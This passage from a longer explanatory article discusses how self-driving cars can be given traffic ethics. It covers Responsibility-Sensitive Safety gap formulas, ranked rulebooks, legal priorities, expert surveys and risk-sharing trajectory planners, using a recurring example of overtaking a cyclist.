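3. Wait for others to give you the right of way, even if it is yours.
4. Be careful where you cannot see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

They then turn the rules into mathematics. To obey the first, a car must keep at least this distance from the vehicle ahead:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *ρa*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

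The symbols, simplified from the original, mean:

- *d* is the smallest safe gap, in metres (or zero, if the formula gives a negative number).
- *v* is the speed of the car behind, and *u* is the speed of the vehicle ahead.
- *ρ* is the time the car behind needs to respond.
- *a* is the hardest it might accelerate during that time.
- *b* is the least it will brake afterwards.
- *B* is the hardest the vehicle ahead might brake.

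The first three terms add up to the distance the car behind needs to stop in the worst case. The last term subtracts the distance the vehicle ahead covers while it stops.

For the car and the cyclist, *v* is 10 m/s and *u* is 5 m/s. Suppose the car takes half a second to respond, might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the cyclist brakes at no more than 5 m/s². The terms are 5, 0.25, 15.1 and 2.5 metres, so the car must stay about 18 metres back. Once it has slowed to the cyclist's speed, it needs less than 5 metres.

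If the gap becomes too short, the car may not accelerate harder than *a* for the next *ρ* seconds, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. The formula allows for this sequence, so the car stops in time. Every later episode also begins from a safe gap, so the same argument applies. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks such proofs, to prove the rule for one vehicle following another. But the guarantee depends on its assumptions, and a cyclist who hits a pothole can stop faster than *B* allows.

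The choice of *B* also determines how cautious the car will be. On a motorway at 108 km/h, with the same values for the car behind and a braking limit of 8 m/s² for the car ahead, the safe gap is 79 metres. It would be 135 metres if the car ahead could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers, because they determine what a driver may assume about everyone else.

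When two vehicles approach each other, the safe gap is the sum of their stopping distances. Suppose the self-driving car crosses the line at 36 km/h to pass the cyclist while another vehicle approaches at 54 km/h. Each driver or system takes a second to respond, and its vehicle might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that second. If the self-driving car then brakes at 4 m/s² and the other vehicle at 3 m/s², they need 29 and 64 metres to stop. The gap must therefore stay above 93 metres until the car is back in its lane. If passing the cyclist takes five seconds, the two vehicles close another 125 metres, so the car needs about 218 metres of clear road before it starts. It has to wait if a bend hides the road after 150 metres.

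RSS is less helpful about how much room to give the cyclist. Its formula for sideways distance prevents contact when the car and the cyclist drift towards each other. If each might accelerate sideways at 1 m/s² for half a second and then correct at the same rate, the formula requires half a metre plus a small margin for wobble. The car could therefore comply with RSS while passing 80 centimetres from the cyclist, which few cyclists would find considerate.

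### Avoiding blame and avoiding harm

RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash, which is a weaker goal than ensuring it is never in one. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman imagines a robotaxi that brakes harder or less predictably than human drivers do, so people keep running into the back of it. Those people might be at fault every time, but if the robotaxi crashes twice as often as a human driver, its passengers are still in more danger.

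RSS would not catch this fault because it lets the vehicle in front brake at up to *B* for any reason and makes the vehicle behind responsible for keeping its distance. Koopman also points out that companies have an incentive to blame others. After two robotaxis hit the same towed vehicle on one trip, the company said the tow truck had positioned it improperly, but later issued a recall to fix the problem in the robotaxis. *The AV Blame Game* (2022) describes a related tactic of defending a car's behaviour as lawful when it was clearly wrong for the situation.

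Soon after RSS came out, Mobileye's chief executive replied to this kind of criticism in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (Shashua, 2017), calling it a misunderstanding that RSS exists to protect manufacturers from liability. A self-driving car with a green light may not hit a vehicle that has run a red light and is blocking the junction, and would be at fault under RSS if it did. The car may also break traffic law to avoid a collision, for instance by crossing a solid line, as long as it does not cause another collision. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* makes this a duty, so the car must veer into the next lane if that is the only way to avoid a crash and it puts nobody else in danger.

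Shashua adds that Mobileye compared RSS with 37 types of crash, which cover 99.4% of six million crashes in a US government study, and found none in which applying RSS put the blame on the wrong party. But that comparison does not address Koopman's complaint that a car can be blameless and still dangerous. The duty to avoid crashes that other people's mistakes would cause is a better answer, because it requires the car to do more than avoid legal blame. However, this duty applies only once a situation has become dangerous, and the robotaxi that brakes too often creates the danger before then. A company that uses RSS should therefore also count every crash its cars are in, whoever caused it.

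### Putting the rules in order

RSS can show when crossing the line is safe, but not whether the cyclist's comfort or the passenger's two minutes justify breaking the law. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) offers a way to write down such priorities. The team developed it at nuTonomy, a self-driving company then owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv.

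In a rulebook, each rule is a function that scores every possible outcome, with 0 for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. A speed limit rule might count the seconds a car spends above the limit, so that a car that has to speed does so only briefly. A rule against harming people might measure the energy of the impact, so that a car that cannot avoid a crash still brakes. Because the planner always has to do something, it never rejects every option as impossible.

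The rulebook then ranks the rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a more important rule on which it does better. These are possible rules and scores for the cyclist when the opposite lane is clear:

| Rule, most important first | Stay behind | Squeeze past in the lane | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe gap to oncoming traffic (metres short) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
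| Give the cyclist 1.5 metres (centimetres short) | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Stay off the solid line (seconds over it) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Avoid delay (seconds lost) | 120 | 0 | 0 |

Squeezing past ranks below both alternatives because it is the only option that breaks the rule about the cyclist's room. Staying behind and crossing the solid line are equal on the first two rules, so the choice between them depends on the rule against crossing the line. The car therefore stays behind, which breaks only the least important rule, the one against delay, and it would do so even if the delay were an hour.

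Ranking the delay rule above the solid-line rule makes the car cross, but it would then also cross to save half a second. A better delay rule might count only delay beyond the first 30 seconds and still rank above the solid-line rule. The car would then stay behind if the line ended soon, but cross to avoid a two-minute delay. If an oncoming car were 150 metres away, that distance would be 68 metres less than the most important rule requires for crossing, so the car would wait.

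A rulebook can leave some pairs of rules unranked. If it doesn't rank avoiding delay against staying behind the solid line, it still excludes squeezing past, but the planner is free to stay behind or cross. Censi and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage because a regulator could rank the most important rules and leave the rest to manufacturers, who could add local rules at the bottom without changing the order above. Censi's team thinks society should settle priorities about safety and liability after public debate. That debate should also cover how much delay justifies breaking the law.

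The team demonstrated a similar choice with planning software for a Renault Zoe, using a stationary vehicle instead of a cyclist. When clearance ranked above lane-keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave room. When the order was reversed, the path stayed in the lane and passed closer to the vehicle.

Another of their experiments supports the objection about blame. The planner was driving at 34 km/h when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the opposite lane and one coming the wrong way down its own. With braking limited to 3.5 m/s², it could not avoid both. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and hit at a lower speed. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at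 a higher speed, sparing the other driver, who had done nothing wrong. Censi and colleagues say that this ranking fully captures the idea behind RSS.

At the time, nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules. The team estimated that they would need about 200 to fully cover Massachusetts or Singapore, including rules as specific as "do not scare farm animals". *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) later presented ways to control a car under such complex legal and cultural requirements.

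### The law as an existing agreement

A rulebook needs someone to supply the order. Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, and collaborators at Ford argue that society already has, through traffic laws, court decisions and the instructions that judges give to juries. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, call this body of law a social contract for driving. They derive an order of priority from it:

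1. The car keeps its duty of care to every road user, and never breaches its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
2. It may break a traffic rule to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, if no lawful action would work, obeying the rule would do more harm and nobody else's safety suffers.
3. Otherwise, it obeys explicit traffic rules.
4. Where a rule calls for judgement, it may choose the option that keeps traffic moving, as long as the risk is reasonable.

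Court opinions support the exception. In *Leming v. Texas*, a Texas court wrote that drivers do not commit an offence if they prudently leave their lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. In *People v. Morris*, a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". The exception for self-driving cars is narrower than that because it requires an imminent collision, so it would not cover driving a passenger with chest pains to a hospital.

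D'Amato and colleagues put the principles into a planner by drawing three boundaries around the car. The outermost marks where other people's movements might force an uncomfortable manoeuvre. The middle one marks the smallest distance that satisfies the duty of care, and this distance varies with speed, weather and the kind of road user. The innermost marks a collision, with a small allowance for sensor error. The planner can consider breaking a traffic rule only if it predicts that the innermost boundary will be breached and that the car can then return to lawful driving or reach a safe stop.

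In the ordinary cyclist case, these principles keep the car behind the cyclist, because no collision is imminent and the car can lawfully wait. The answer might change if local law allowed drivers to cross the line to get round an obstruction, because the company would then have to judge whether a slow cyclist counts as one. D'Amato and colleagues accept that strict obedience may slow traffic, but they argue that a company that thinks a rule is pointless should raise it with regulators, because otherwise programmers would be choosing which laws to follow. Obedient cars also give lawmakers a tool they lack with human drivers, since changing the law changes how the cars drive. Ford has a policy of always following the law, and Gerdes told Stanford HAI that there is no legal basis for letting self-driving cars speed because humans do.

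Now suppose the cyclist falls into the car's path, too close for it to stop. If the opposite lane is empty, the car crosses the line to avoid the cyclist, then returns. If swerving would endanger someone in the oncoming lane, the car brakes fully and steers within its lane, even if it hits the cyclist. It does not compare the number of victims or how badly they might be hurt. This approach applies the duty of care to dilemmas and resembles the German ban on sacrificing people who have no part in creating the risk.

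Gerdes's moral reason is that people who follow the rules should be able to expect that no car will deliberately swerve into them, and the practical one is that nobody can reliably predict how a crash will turn out. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, likewise argues that a car should not swerve in a dilemma case if that puts other people at risk. Lawlor thinks even people who would divert the tram in the original trolley problem should accept this.

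The approach treats a collision as harm regardless of severity, so in some cases the car may hit a cyclist at a speed that could kill rather than scrape an oncoming lorry whose driver would probably be unhurt. Gerdes also describes the conflict as one to resolve with the person who created it, but a cyclist who fell because of a pothole did nothing wrong.

The size of the duty-of-care boundary also matters. Suppose the oncoming car is 90 metres away when the cyclist falls, and the self-driving car needs two seconds in the opposite lane to pass. At the speeds used earlier, the two cars would still be 40 metres apart when it returned to its lane. But if engineers set the boundary at the 93 metres that RSS requires, the planner would reject the swerve and the car might hit the cyclist. D'Amato and colleagues warn that a boundary this conservative can rule out useful evasive action, and say that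 the RSS following distance is considerably longer than the law demands.

### What experts would have the car do

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 specialists about a nearly identical case. Twelve worked in universities and six in industry, mostly in the Netherlands, the United States and Britain. Their fields included motion planning, ethics, law and traffic psychology.

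The researchers began with meaningful human control, which in this study means that a vehicle should respond to people's reasons for wanting it to act in a certain way. They first asked what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason, including safety, obeying the law, fairness, efficiency, comfort, local customs, emissions and clear communication with other road users.

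The experts then watched a video of a car carrying a passenger to an important meeting. The car catches up with a cyclist travelling at half its speed on a road with a double yellow line, and the opposite lane is empty. Those who expected the car to stay behind mostly cited the law and safety. Those who expected it to overtake gave more varied reasons, and several assumed that a human driver would lose patience and take over.

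Some experts also said what the car *should* do. Only one, the sole expert on the law of self-driving vehicles, said explicitly that it should stay behind the cyclist. Several others wanted it to cross the line, arguing that a car crawling behind a cyclist could hold up traffic, tempt other drivers into risks and make the cyclist anxious. Safety was therefore a reason for either choice, depending on whether an expert was considering the manoeuvre or the traffic queuing behind the car.

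From the answers, Suryana and colleagues drew up a framework with three guidelines:

- Safety always comes first.
- If strict obedience to the law gets in the way of comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should act pragmatically, provided that safety is fully maintained.
- Obeying the law remains the default, but the car may make limited exceptions for values that matter more.

The framework also includes five circumstances that affect which reasons people give: local law, the car's technical abilities, its level of automation, the traffic, and differences between individuals.

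This is evidence that some specialists disagree with the strict approach, but it does not establish how many. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and referrals, and when they asked about the video, they asked what would happen rather than what should happen. Experts who volunteered a moral view may differ from those who did not. The condition that safety be "fully maintained" is no easier to apply literally than Asimov's first law, because any overtaking manoeuvre carries some risk.

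The experts' framework would let the car decide on the spot, within limits, that a traffic rule does not fit the situation, but D'Amato and colleagues would let it do so only to avoid a collision and would leave other exceptions to lawmakers. In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) examine what it would take to let vehicles break rules for road safety, using speeding and mounting the pavement as examples. They also want such vehicles to operate with appropriate transparency.

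A written exception would be the best solution in the cyclist example. One British expert in the 2025 study said that drivers in the UK may overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 miles an hour on such a road. Such an exception gives most of the benefit the experts want without letting each company choose which laws its cars will break. It can still be frustrating when a case falls just outside the limit, as it does here, where the cyclist is riding at 11 miles an hour.

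### How written rules go wrong

Rules can conflict in ways that nobody noticed when writing them. Suppose the law requires cars to give cyclists 1.5 metres of room and forbids both crossing the centre line and holding up traffic. A car behind a slow cyclist in a narrow lane cannot obey all three rules. A rulebook will still produce an answer, but it may be a bad one if the engineers never considered that combination. With 200 rules, there are 19,900 pairs that could conflict. Sorting the rules into a dozen groups leaves only 66 pairs of groups to rank, but engineers must still settle the conflicts inside each group.

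A strict ranking can also give too much importance to tiny violations. If giving the cyclist room ranks above not crossing the solid line, the car will cross the line even when staying behind it would leave the gap only one centimetre short of 1.5 metres, though its sensors may not measure that accurately. Engineers can add a tolerance to each rule, or weigh some rules against one another instead of ranking them.

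Words such as "reasonable" cause a different problem, because somebody has to decide which numbers are reasonable. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for American state traffic laws, requires drivers to follow no more closely than is "reasonable and prudent". RSS replaces those words with numbers. Changing the response time in the first example from half a second to a full second increases the safe distance from 18 metres to more than 26. RSS is also meant to separate assertive driving from aggressive driving, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes that line as fundamentally social because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

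Courts only occasionally help to clarify vague traffic rules, because few traffic cases are appealed and a ruling in one state does not bind courts in another. They can also be stricter than an engineer might expect. A Florida court held that parking more than 12 inches from the kerb justified a police stop. A company should therefore record the number it picked for each vague word, so that a regulator can challenge it before a crash.

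Even a simple condition like "the opposite lane is empty" needs a probability threshold, because a car's sensors can't establish it with certainty. Suppose 3,000 cars each overtake one cyclist a day, each with an estimated 99.99% probability that the lane is clear. If that estimate is accurate, one of them will pull out towards an oncoming vehicle about every three days. Most of those mistakes might end with somebody braking, but the threshold looks much less safe for a fleet than for a single car.

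Engineers can respond to this uncertainty by making the car more cautious, but that creates other problems. The car in the example needs 218 metres of clear road to pass the cyclist. If oncoming cars arrive every ten seconds at 54 km/h, they are only 150 metres apart, so the self-driving car will never overtake. Drivers stuck behind may then try to pass both the car and the cyclist. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed RSS partly to avoid such overcautious driving, which they say confuses other drivers and blocks traffic.

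Other people may also learn to exploit a car that always gives way. They have a clear incentive, but there is little public evidence of how often this happens. On the motorway, a driver who moves into the middle of the 79-metre gap forces the self-driving car to drop back about 40 metres. This delays its passenger by less than two seconds, so the car can reasonably give way. At a busy crossing without lights, pedestrians who know that the car will always stop could keep it waiting for much longer.

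Human drivers deter some of this because nobody is sure that they will stop. A self-driving car should not copy them, since the deterrent works only if the car might hit someone. It can still make its intentions clearer. Two experts in the 2025 study described merging as adjusting speed and spacing so that other drivers respond safely and predictably. At the crossing, the car could creep forward when there is a gap and stop if anyone steps out.

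## Sharing risk between passengers, pedestrians and other road users

A vehicle that obeys every traffic rule can still choose among many trajectories, and each divides the risk differently. In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) shows that even a car's position within its lane affects who bears the risk, using the example of a car with a lorry on one side and a cyclist on the other. Moving towards the cyclist puts the cyclist in more danger, while moving towards the lorry puts the car's passengers in more danger because the lorry is much heavier.

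A selfish planner counts only the danger to the car's passengers, an altruistic planner counts only the danger to everyone else, and a collective planner counts both. Carmakers have a commercial reason to prefer selfish planners, because the people surveyed by Bonnefon and colleagues would rather buy a car that protects them.

A team at the Technical University of Munich has published a collective planner in full, including its code. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) explains how the planner estimates risk and divides it among road users. The final version of the paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023.

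### Estimating the risk of a trajectory

The planner first generates trajectories for the next two seconds, which differ in how far the car moves sideways and in its final speed. It then estimates the risk that each trajectory poses to each nearby road user.

A neural network predicts where each road user will be at each moment, giving a most likely position and a bell-shaped spread of probability around it. The planner calculates the probability of a collision by adding up the probability that falls within the area the car's body would occupy.

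The calculation covers only uncertainty about where other people will go. It leaves out errors in locating them or in controlling the car, and it omits anyone the sensors miss. Geisslinger also points out that the bell-shaped spread of predicted positions extends beyond the edge of the road, where a vehicle cannot drive. Because some of the probability falls there, the planner underestimates the chance of a collision on the road.

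Harm is a number from 0 to 1, equal to the probability that the collision would cause an injury rated "serious" or worse on a standard medical scale. It depends mainly on how much the collision changes a person's speed:

Δ*v* = *m*₂ / (*m*₁ + *m*₂) × √(*v*₁² + *v*₂² − 2*v*₁*v*₂ cos *α*)

*H* = 1 / (1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*₂))

The symbols, slightly changed from the original, mean:

- Δ*v* is the change in the person's speed, and *H* is the harm to them.
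- *m*₁ and *v*₁ are the mass and speed of the person with their vehicle or bicycle.
- *m*₂ and *v*₂ are the mass and speed of whatever they collide with.
- *α* is the angle between the two directions of travel.
- *c*₀, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants that the team fitted to American crash records. The last depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact.

Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 36 km/h hits a cyclist from behind. The cyclist is riding at 18 km/h and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by 4.7 m/s and the car's by only 0.3 m/s. If the car instead hits an oncoming car of the same weight travelling at 54 km/h, the speed of each changes by 12.5 m/s. The second formula converts these changes into harm, using separate constants for people with and without a vehicle body around them, so it gives a cyclist a higher harm value than a car passenger for the same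 change in speed.

The formula leaves out property damage and people's age and sex, in line with the German rules. It also leaves out the number of people in each vehicle, which the planner usually cannot detect in other cars. But a driverless taxi can detect when it is empty, and should then count harm to its own occupants as zero.

The planner multiplies probability by harm for each moment of the trajectory, and takes the highest result as that person's risk.

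### Setting a maximum acceptable risk

The planner next sorts the trajectories into four levels. The lowest level contains trajectories the car physically cannot follow, and the second contains those that would hit something if everyone moved as predicted. The third contains trajectories that exceed the maximum acceptable risk, which the car may follow only if no trajectory stays within that limit. The highest level contains the remaining trajectories, which are valid.

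The car always chooses a trajectory from the highest level that contains one. It compares valid trajectories by risk, comfort and travel time. If none is valid, it considers only risk, even if the passenger is in a hurry.

Geisslinger tested the threshold on a simulated country road, where the car came up behind a slow scooter while lorries approached in the other lane. Without a threshold, the car overtook, because the further its speed fell below its target, the more risk it would accept to speed up. With a threshold of 1 in 10 million, it stayed behind the scooter, although it had no rule about overtaking.

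The threshold works only if the car plans far enough ahead. Geisslinger found that a car planning one second ahead instead of two could get into situations whose risk it had not predicted. Preliminary tests showed no significant benefit from planning more than two seconds ahead. But passing the cyclist in the earlier example takes about five seconds, so such a planner also needs a separate check that the road is clear for the whole manoeuvre.

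The right threshold depends on how often the fleet takes the risk. Suppose 3,000 cars each make one manoeuvre a day that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of seriously injuring one other person. If the estimates are accurate, the fleet will seriously injure somebody about once a month. At 1 in 10 million, it will do so about once every nine years. Real cars make many such manoeuvres a day, so a company should set the threshold based on how many injuries would be tolerable for the whole fleet.

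### Four terms for dividing the risk

Among the valid trajectories, the planner has to decide how to compare one person's risk with another's. Its cost function does this with four terms, each based on a different ethical principle:

risk cost = *aT* + *bE* + *cW* − *aD*

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are weights, and the terms are:

- ***T*, total risk.** This is the average risk of everyone involved. Reducing it reduces the total, whoever benefits.
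- ***E*, equality.** The planner takes the difference in risk between each pair of people and averages these differences.
- ***W*, the worst-off.** This is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable. The planner raises it to a power to make it about as small as the other terms. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society gives priority to its worst-off members.
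- ***D*, responsibility.** The planner multiplies each person's risk by their share of responsibility for it, a number from 0 to just under 1, and averages the results. Subtracting this term makes the risk of a responsible person count for less.

A person can be responsible for a collision in three ways. The first is breaking a traffic rule. The planner works out the area that each road user can legally reach, and a road user bears some responsibility if the collision would happen outside their area. The second is bringing a heavy vehicle onto the road, for which drivers bear a small share of responsibility. The third is having had a better chance to prevent the collision, like a driver who runs into the car ahead.

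The preprint misprints the formula by repeating total risk as the last term, which would cancel total risk out. Its text shows that the last term should be responsibility, and Geisslinger's thesis prints it correctly. Unlike the preprint, the thesis also divides that term by the number of road users. Without this division, in a scene with three people, the first and last terms together would reward the car for endangering anyone whose share of responsibility was above one third.

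Suppose the car on its way to the station is behind the cyclist again, but the centre line is now broken, so it may legally cross. It can pass close, pass wide or wait. The risks in this table are invented, and much higher than real ones to keep the figures readable:

| Option | Risk to passenger | Risk to cyclist | Risk to oncoming driver | Total-risk term | Equality term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
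| Pass close | 0.0001 | 0.0060 | 0.0002 | 0.0021 | 0.0039 |
| Pass wide | 0.0012 | 0.0018 | 0.0012 | 0.0014 | 0.0004 |
| Wait | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0.00017 | 0.0002 |

The equality term for passing close is the average of three differences: 0.0059 between the passenger and the cyclist, 0.0001 between the passenger and the oncoming driver, and 0.0058 between the cyclist and the oncoming driver.

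A selfish planner passes close to the cyclist because this gives the passenger the lowest risk. It ignores the cyclist's risk, which is 60 times as high. A maximum acceptable risk of 0.002 for each person rules out passing close and leaves the other two options.

Waiting is better than passing wide on both total risk and equality, but it delays the passenger by two minutes. If these two terms each have a weight of 1, and the other two terms are left out for now, the risk cost is 0.0018 for passing wide and 0.00037 for waiting. If each second of delay adds 0.00001, waiting has a total cost of about 0.0016, so the car waits. If each second adds 0.00002, the total is about 0.0028 and the car passes wide. The outcome therefore depends on the weight given to travel time, which has nothing to do with how the planner divides risk between people.

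### Results from 2,000 simulated scenes

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one and a standard one that does not account for risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenes from cities, country roads and motorways, and weighted the principles in their own planner equally.

The standard planner produced the highest risks for everyone. The collective planner exposed the car's passengers to about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but it exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less. In the collisions that happened, however, the selfish and collective planners did similar amounts of harm to people outside the car. The researchers attribute this mismatch between estimated risk and harm to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of accidents.

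Geisslinger's thesis repeats the test with weights from a survey, which gave total risk the most weight, and reports detailed figures. Each figure in the table is the total harm from all collisions, which is roughly the number of serious injuries that the harm formula predicts. The column for other vehicles is the thesis's figure for third parties minus the figures for pedestrians and cyclists.

| Planner | The car's passengers | Pedestrians and cyclists | People in other vehicles | Total |
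|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Collective, survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

Most of the improvement came from considering risk at all. The selfish planner cut total harm by nearly half compared with the standard planner, and harm to people outside the car by more than half. When a car avoids a collision to protect its passengers, it usually protects the other party too.

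Replacing the selfish planner with the collective one reduced total harm by only 2% but more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the car's own passengers. However, harm to people in other vehicles rose about twice as much as harm to the passengers (1.07 compared with 0.51). That increase is harder to justify, because the people in other vehicles, unlike the passengers, did not choose to ride in the self-driving car. These numbers are small, so a few different collisions could change the pattern.

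When Geisslinger added a maximum acceptable risk of 1 in 100,000 to the collective planner, total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00. This reduction is about ten times the difference in total harm between the selfish and collective planners. The division of harm between the groups was largely unchanged.

A stricter threshold of 1 in a million raised harm again, to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this to the other vehicles in the simulation, which follow fixed paths and never react. If the car slows down to be safe, the vehicle behind may drive into it, a collision a human driver would usually avoid.

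The same limitation kept the team from testing the responsibility term, since it makes little sense to hold a driver responsible for failing to brake when the simulation does not allow braking. Many of the scenes were also designed to be dangerous. In a 2023 competition that used scenes of this kind, the winning planners solved 36% to 50% of them. The results are therefore better evidence of how the planners differ than of how often they would crash in ordinary traffic.

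### What other drivers know about the car

Two road users can face different risks from the same manoeuvre because they have different information. When a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, the car may have a precise planned path while the other driver does not know it is there. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, built a planner that estimates the risk from each road user's perspective, by calculating how uncertain the car is about other road users' movements and how uncertain they are likely to be about the car's.

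The Munich planner accounts for some such differences between road users, although the researchers say it accounts for none. Its harm formula gives the driver of a small car a higher figure than the driver of the lorry that hits it. But it does leave out what other people can predict about the car.

Tolksdorf and colleagues ran selfish, altruistic and collective versions of their planner in 683 simulated scenes. They repeated the altruistic and collective runs with low, moderate and high uncertainty among the other road users.

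The collective version exposed the car to 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than the selfish version did, but reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. This made little difference to the passenger's progress. At a T-junction, the collective car covered an average of about 52 metres per run, within about 1% of the selfish car's distance. The selfish car tended to turn in front of approaching traffic, while the collective one tended to let it pass first.

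The altruistic version did worst overall. It put its own passengers at much greater risk without consistently making other people much safer than the collective version did. At the T-junction, it even came closer to other vehicles on average. A planner that gives no weight to its own passengers is therefore a poor way to protect other people, and it would also be hard to sell.

The car also drove differently depending on how well others could predict it. In one merging scene, the collective version accelerated into a narrow gap between two vehicles when other drivers had a good idea of what it would do. When they were less certain, it slowed down and merged into a larger gap behind them. Such caution seems sensible when, for example, the car is in another driver's blind spot.

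But the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and used the same level for everyone in a scene, because models that estimate what others expect of a self-driving car are still at an early stage. If a real car overestimated how well others could predict it, it would surprise them by taking narrow gaps. The other vehicles again did not react to the car, and 547 of the 683 scenes took place at the same T-junction, so the percentages may not apply to other roads.

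### Teaching a network to share risk

The planners described so far calculate the risk of each trajectory while the car is driving, but a neural network can instead learn in advance to choose safer trajectories. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained one with reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions in a simulator and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The network earned reward for reaching its destination, keeping up its speed and driving smoothly, and lost reward for crashing. It also had to keep a separate risk score below a limit. That score used the Munich terms for total risk, equality and the worst-off, but not the term for responsibility.

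Li and Okhrin trained the network on 1,300 scenes from recordings of American traffic. The risk cost was close to zero most of the time, so the network could learn little from ordinary moments. They therefore replayed rare dangerous moments more often during training.

They then tested the collective network on 75 new scenes, against a selfish version that counted only the car's own risk and a standard network trained only to maximize reward. With the strictest limit, the average risk to other people was 0.071 for the collective network, 0.099 for the selfish version and 0.398 for the standard one. The car's own risk was 0.029, 0.041 and 0.082, respectively.

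In one scene, the car was behind a cyclist on a two-way road with congestion in the opposite lane. The standard network tried to overtake and left the cyclist very little room, while the collective network stayed behind the cyclist.

Li and Okhrin's results give only weak support to their conclusion that protecting others also makes the car's own passengers safer. With the loosest limit, the selfish version had the lower risk for its own passengers, 0.025 compared with 0.031. The researchers also applied the same numerical limits to two different formulas, so a limit of 0.6 may have been stricter for the collective network. The results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.074 for the 0.071 figure.

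In another of their comparisons, a simpler network without a memory of recent moments, trained with the same collective cost and the strictest limit, put other people at an average risk of 0.213, while its selfish counterpart put them at 0.158. A fair cost function therefore does not guarantee that a network will learn to drive fairly, so a company has to measure the risks that the trained network creates.

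During training, the researchers calculated the risk to pedestrians and cyclists using the paths these people later took in the recording, with some random error added. A car on the road can't know these paths in advance.

### When the principles conflict

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the Munich planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, which appeared in the same journal as the planner. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, they argued that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that some of the principles can directly oppose each other. The Munich team does not appear to have published a reply.

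In the thesis, Geisslinger accepts that the principles conflict and sees this as a reason to combine them, because each one alone can lead to a choice that most people would reject. For example, a planner based only on equality would choose certain, maximum harm to two people over a 10% chance of a slight injury to one of them, since the first option treats them equally. Combining the principles makes such extreme choices less likely, but the planner can still make bad ones.

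The equality term falls when the person in most danger becomes safer, but also when the safest person becomes less safe. In the cyclist example, waiting gives the passenger, cyclist and oncoming driver risks of 0.0002, 0.0003 and 0. Suppose the car could wait in a different position that raised the passenger's and oncoming driver's risks to 0.0003 and left the cyclist's unchanged. The equality term would fall to zero and, with equal weights, the risk cost would fall from 0.00037 to 0.0003. The planner would therefore choose the new position, even though it would make two people less safe and nobody safer.

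Giving equality at most half the weight of total risk prevents the planner from making the safest person worse off just to equalise risk. If there are *n* people and the lowest risk rises by a small amount *x*, total risk (the average) rises by *x*/*n* and the equality term falls by 2*x*/*n*, so with a higher equality weight the change would count as an improvement. The equal weights in the Munich team's first simulations exceeded this limit, but the later survey weights did not. If the planner also discounts the risk to responsible people, the limit has to be lower.

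Even when equalizing risk makes some people safer, it can harm others more. In Geisslinger's simulations, the planner that considered only equality caused 0.69 less harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the one that considered only total risk, but 5.42 more to its own passengers.

The **worst-off** term ignores probability, so it can harm the people it should protect. Suppose hitting the cyclist would do harm of 0.3, and a head-on crash, which could happen only if the car passes wide, would do harm of 0.6. The term then favours passing close over passing wide, even though passing close more than triples the cyclist's risk.

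The power to which the planner raises the harm can make this problem worse. When the power is 10, the term that contains it is about 0.006 for passing wide and almost zero for passing close. If the three terms have equal weights, the risk cost is then 0.0060 for passing close and 0.0078 for passing wide. If the car could not wait, it would pass close to the cyclist unless doing so exceeded the maximum acceptable risk.

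The simulations support this objection. The planner that used only the worst-off term did more harm to pedestrians and cyclists (5.10) than the selfish planner did (3.41).

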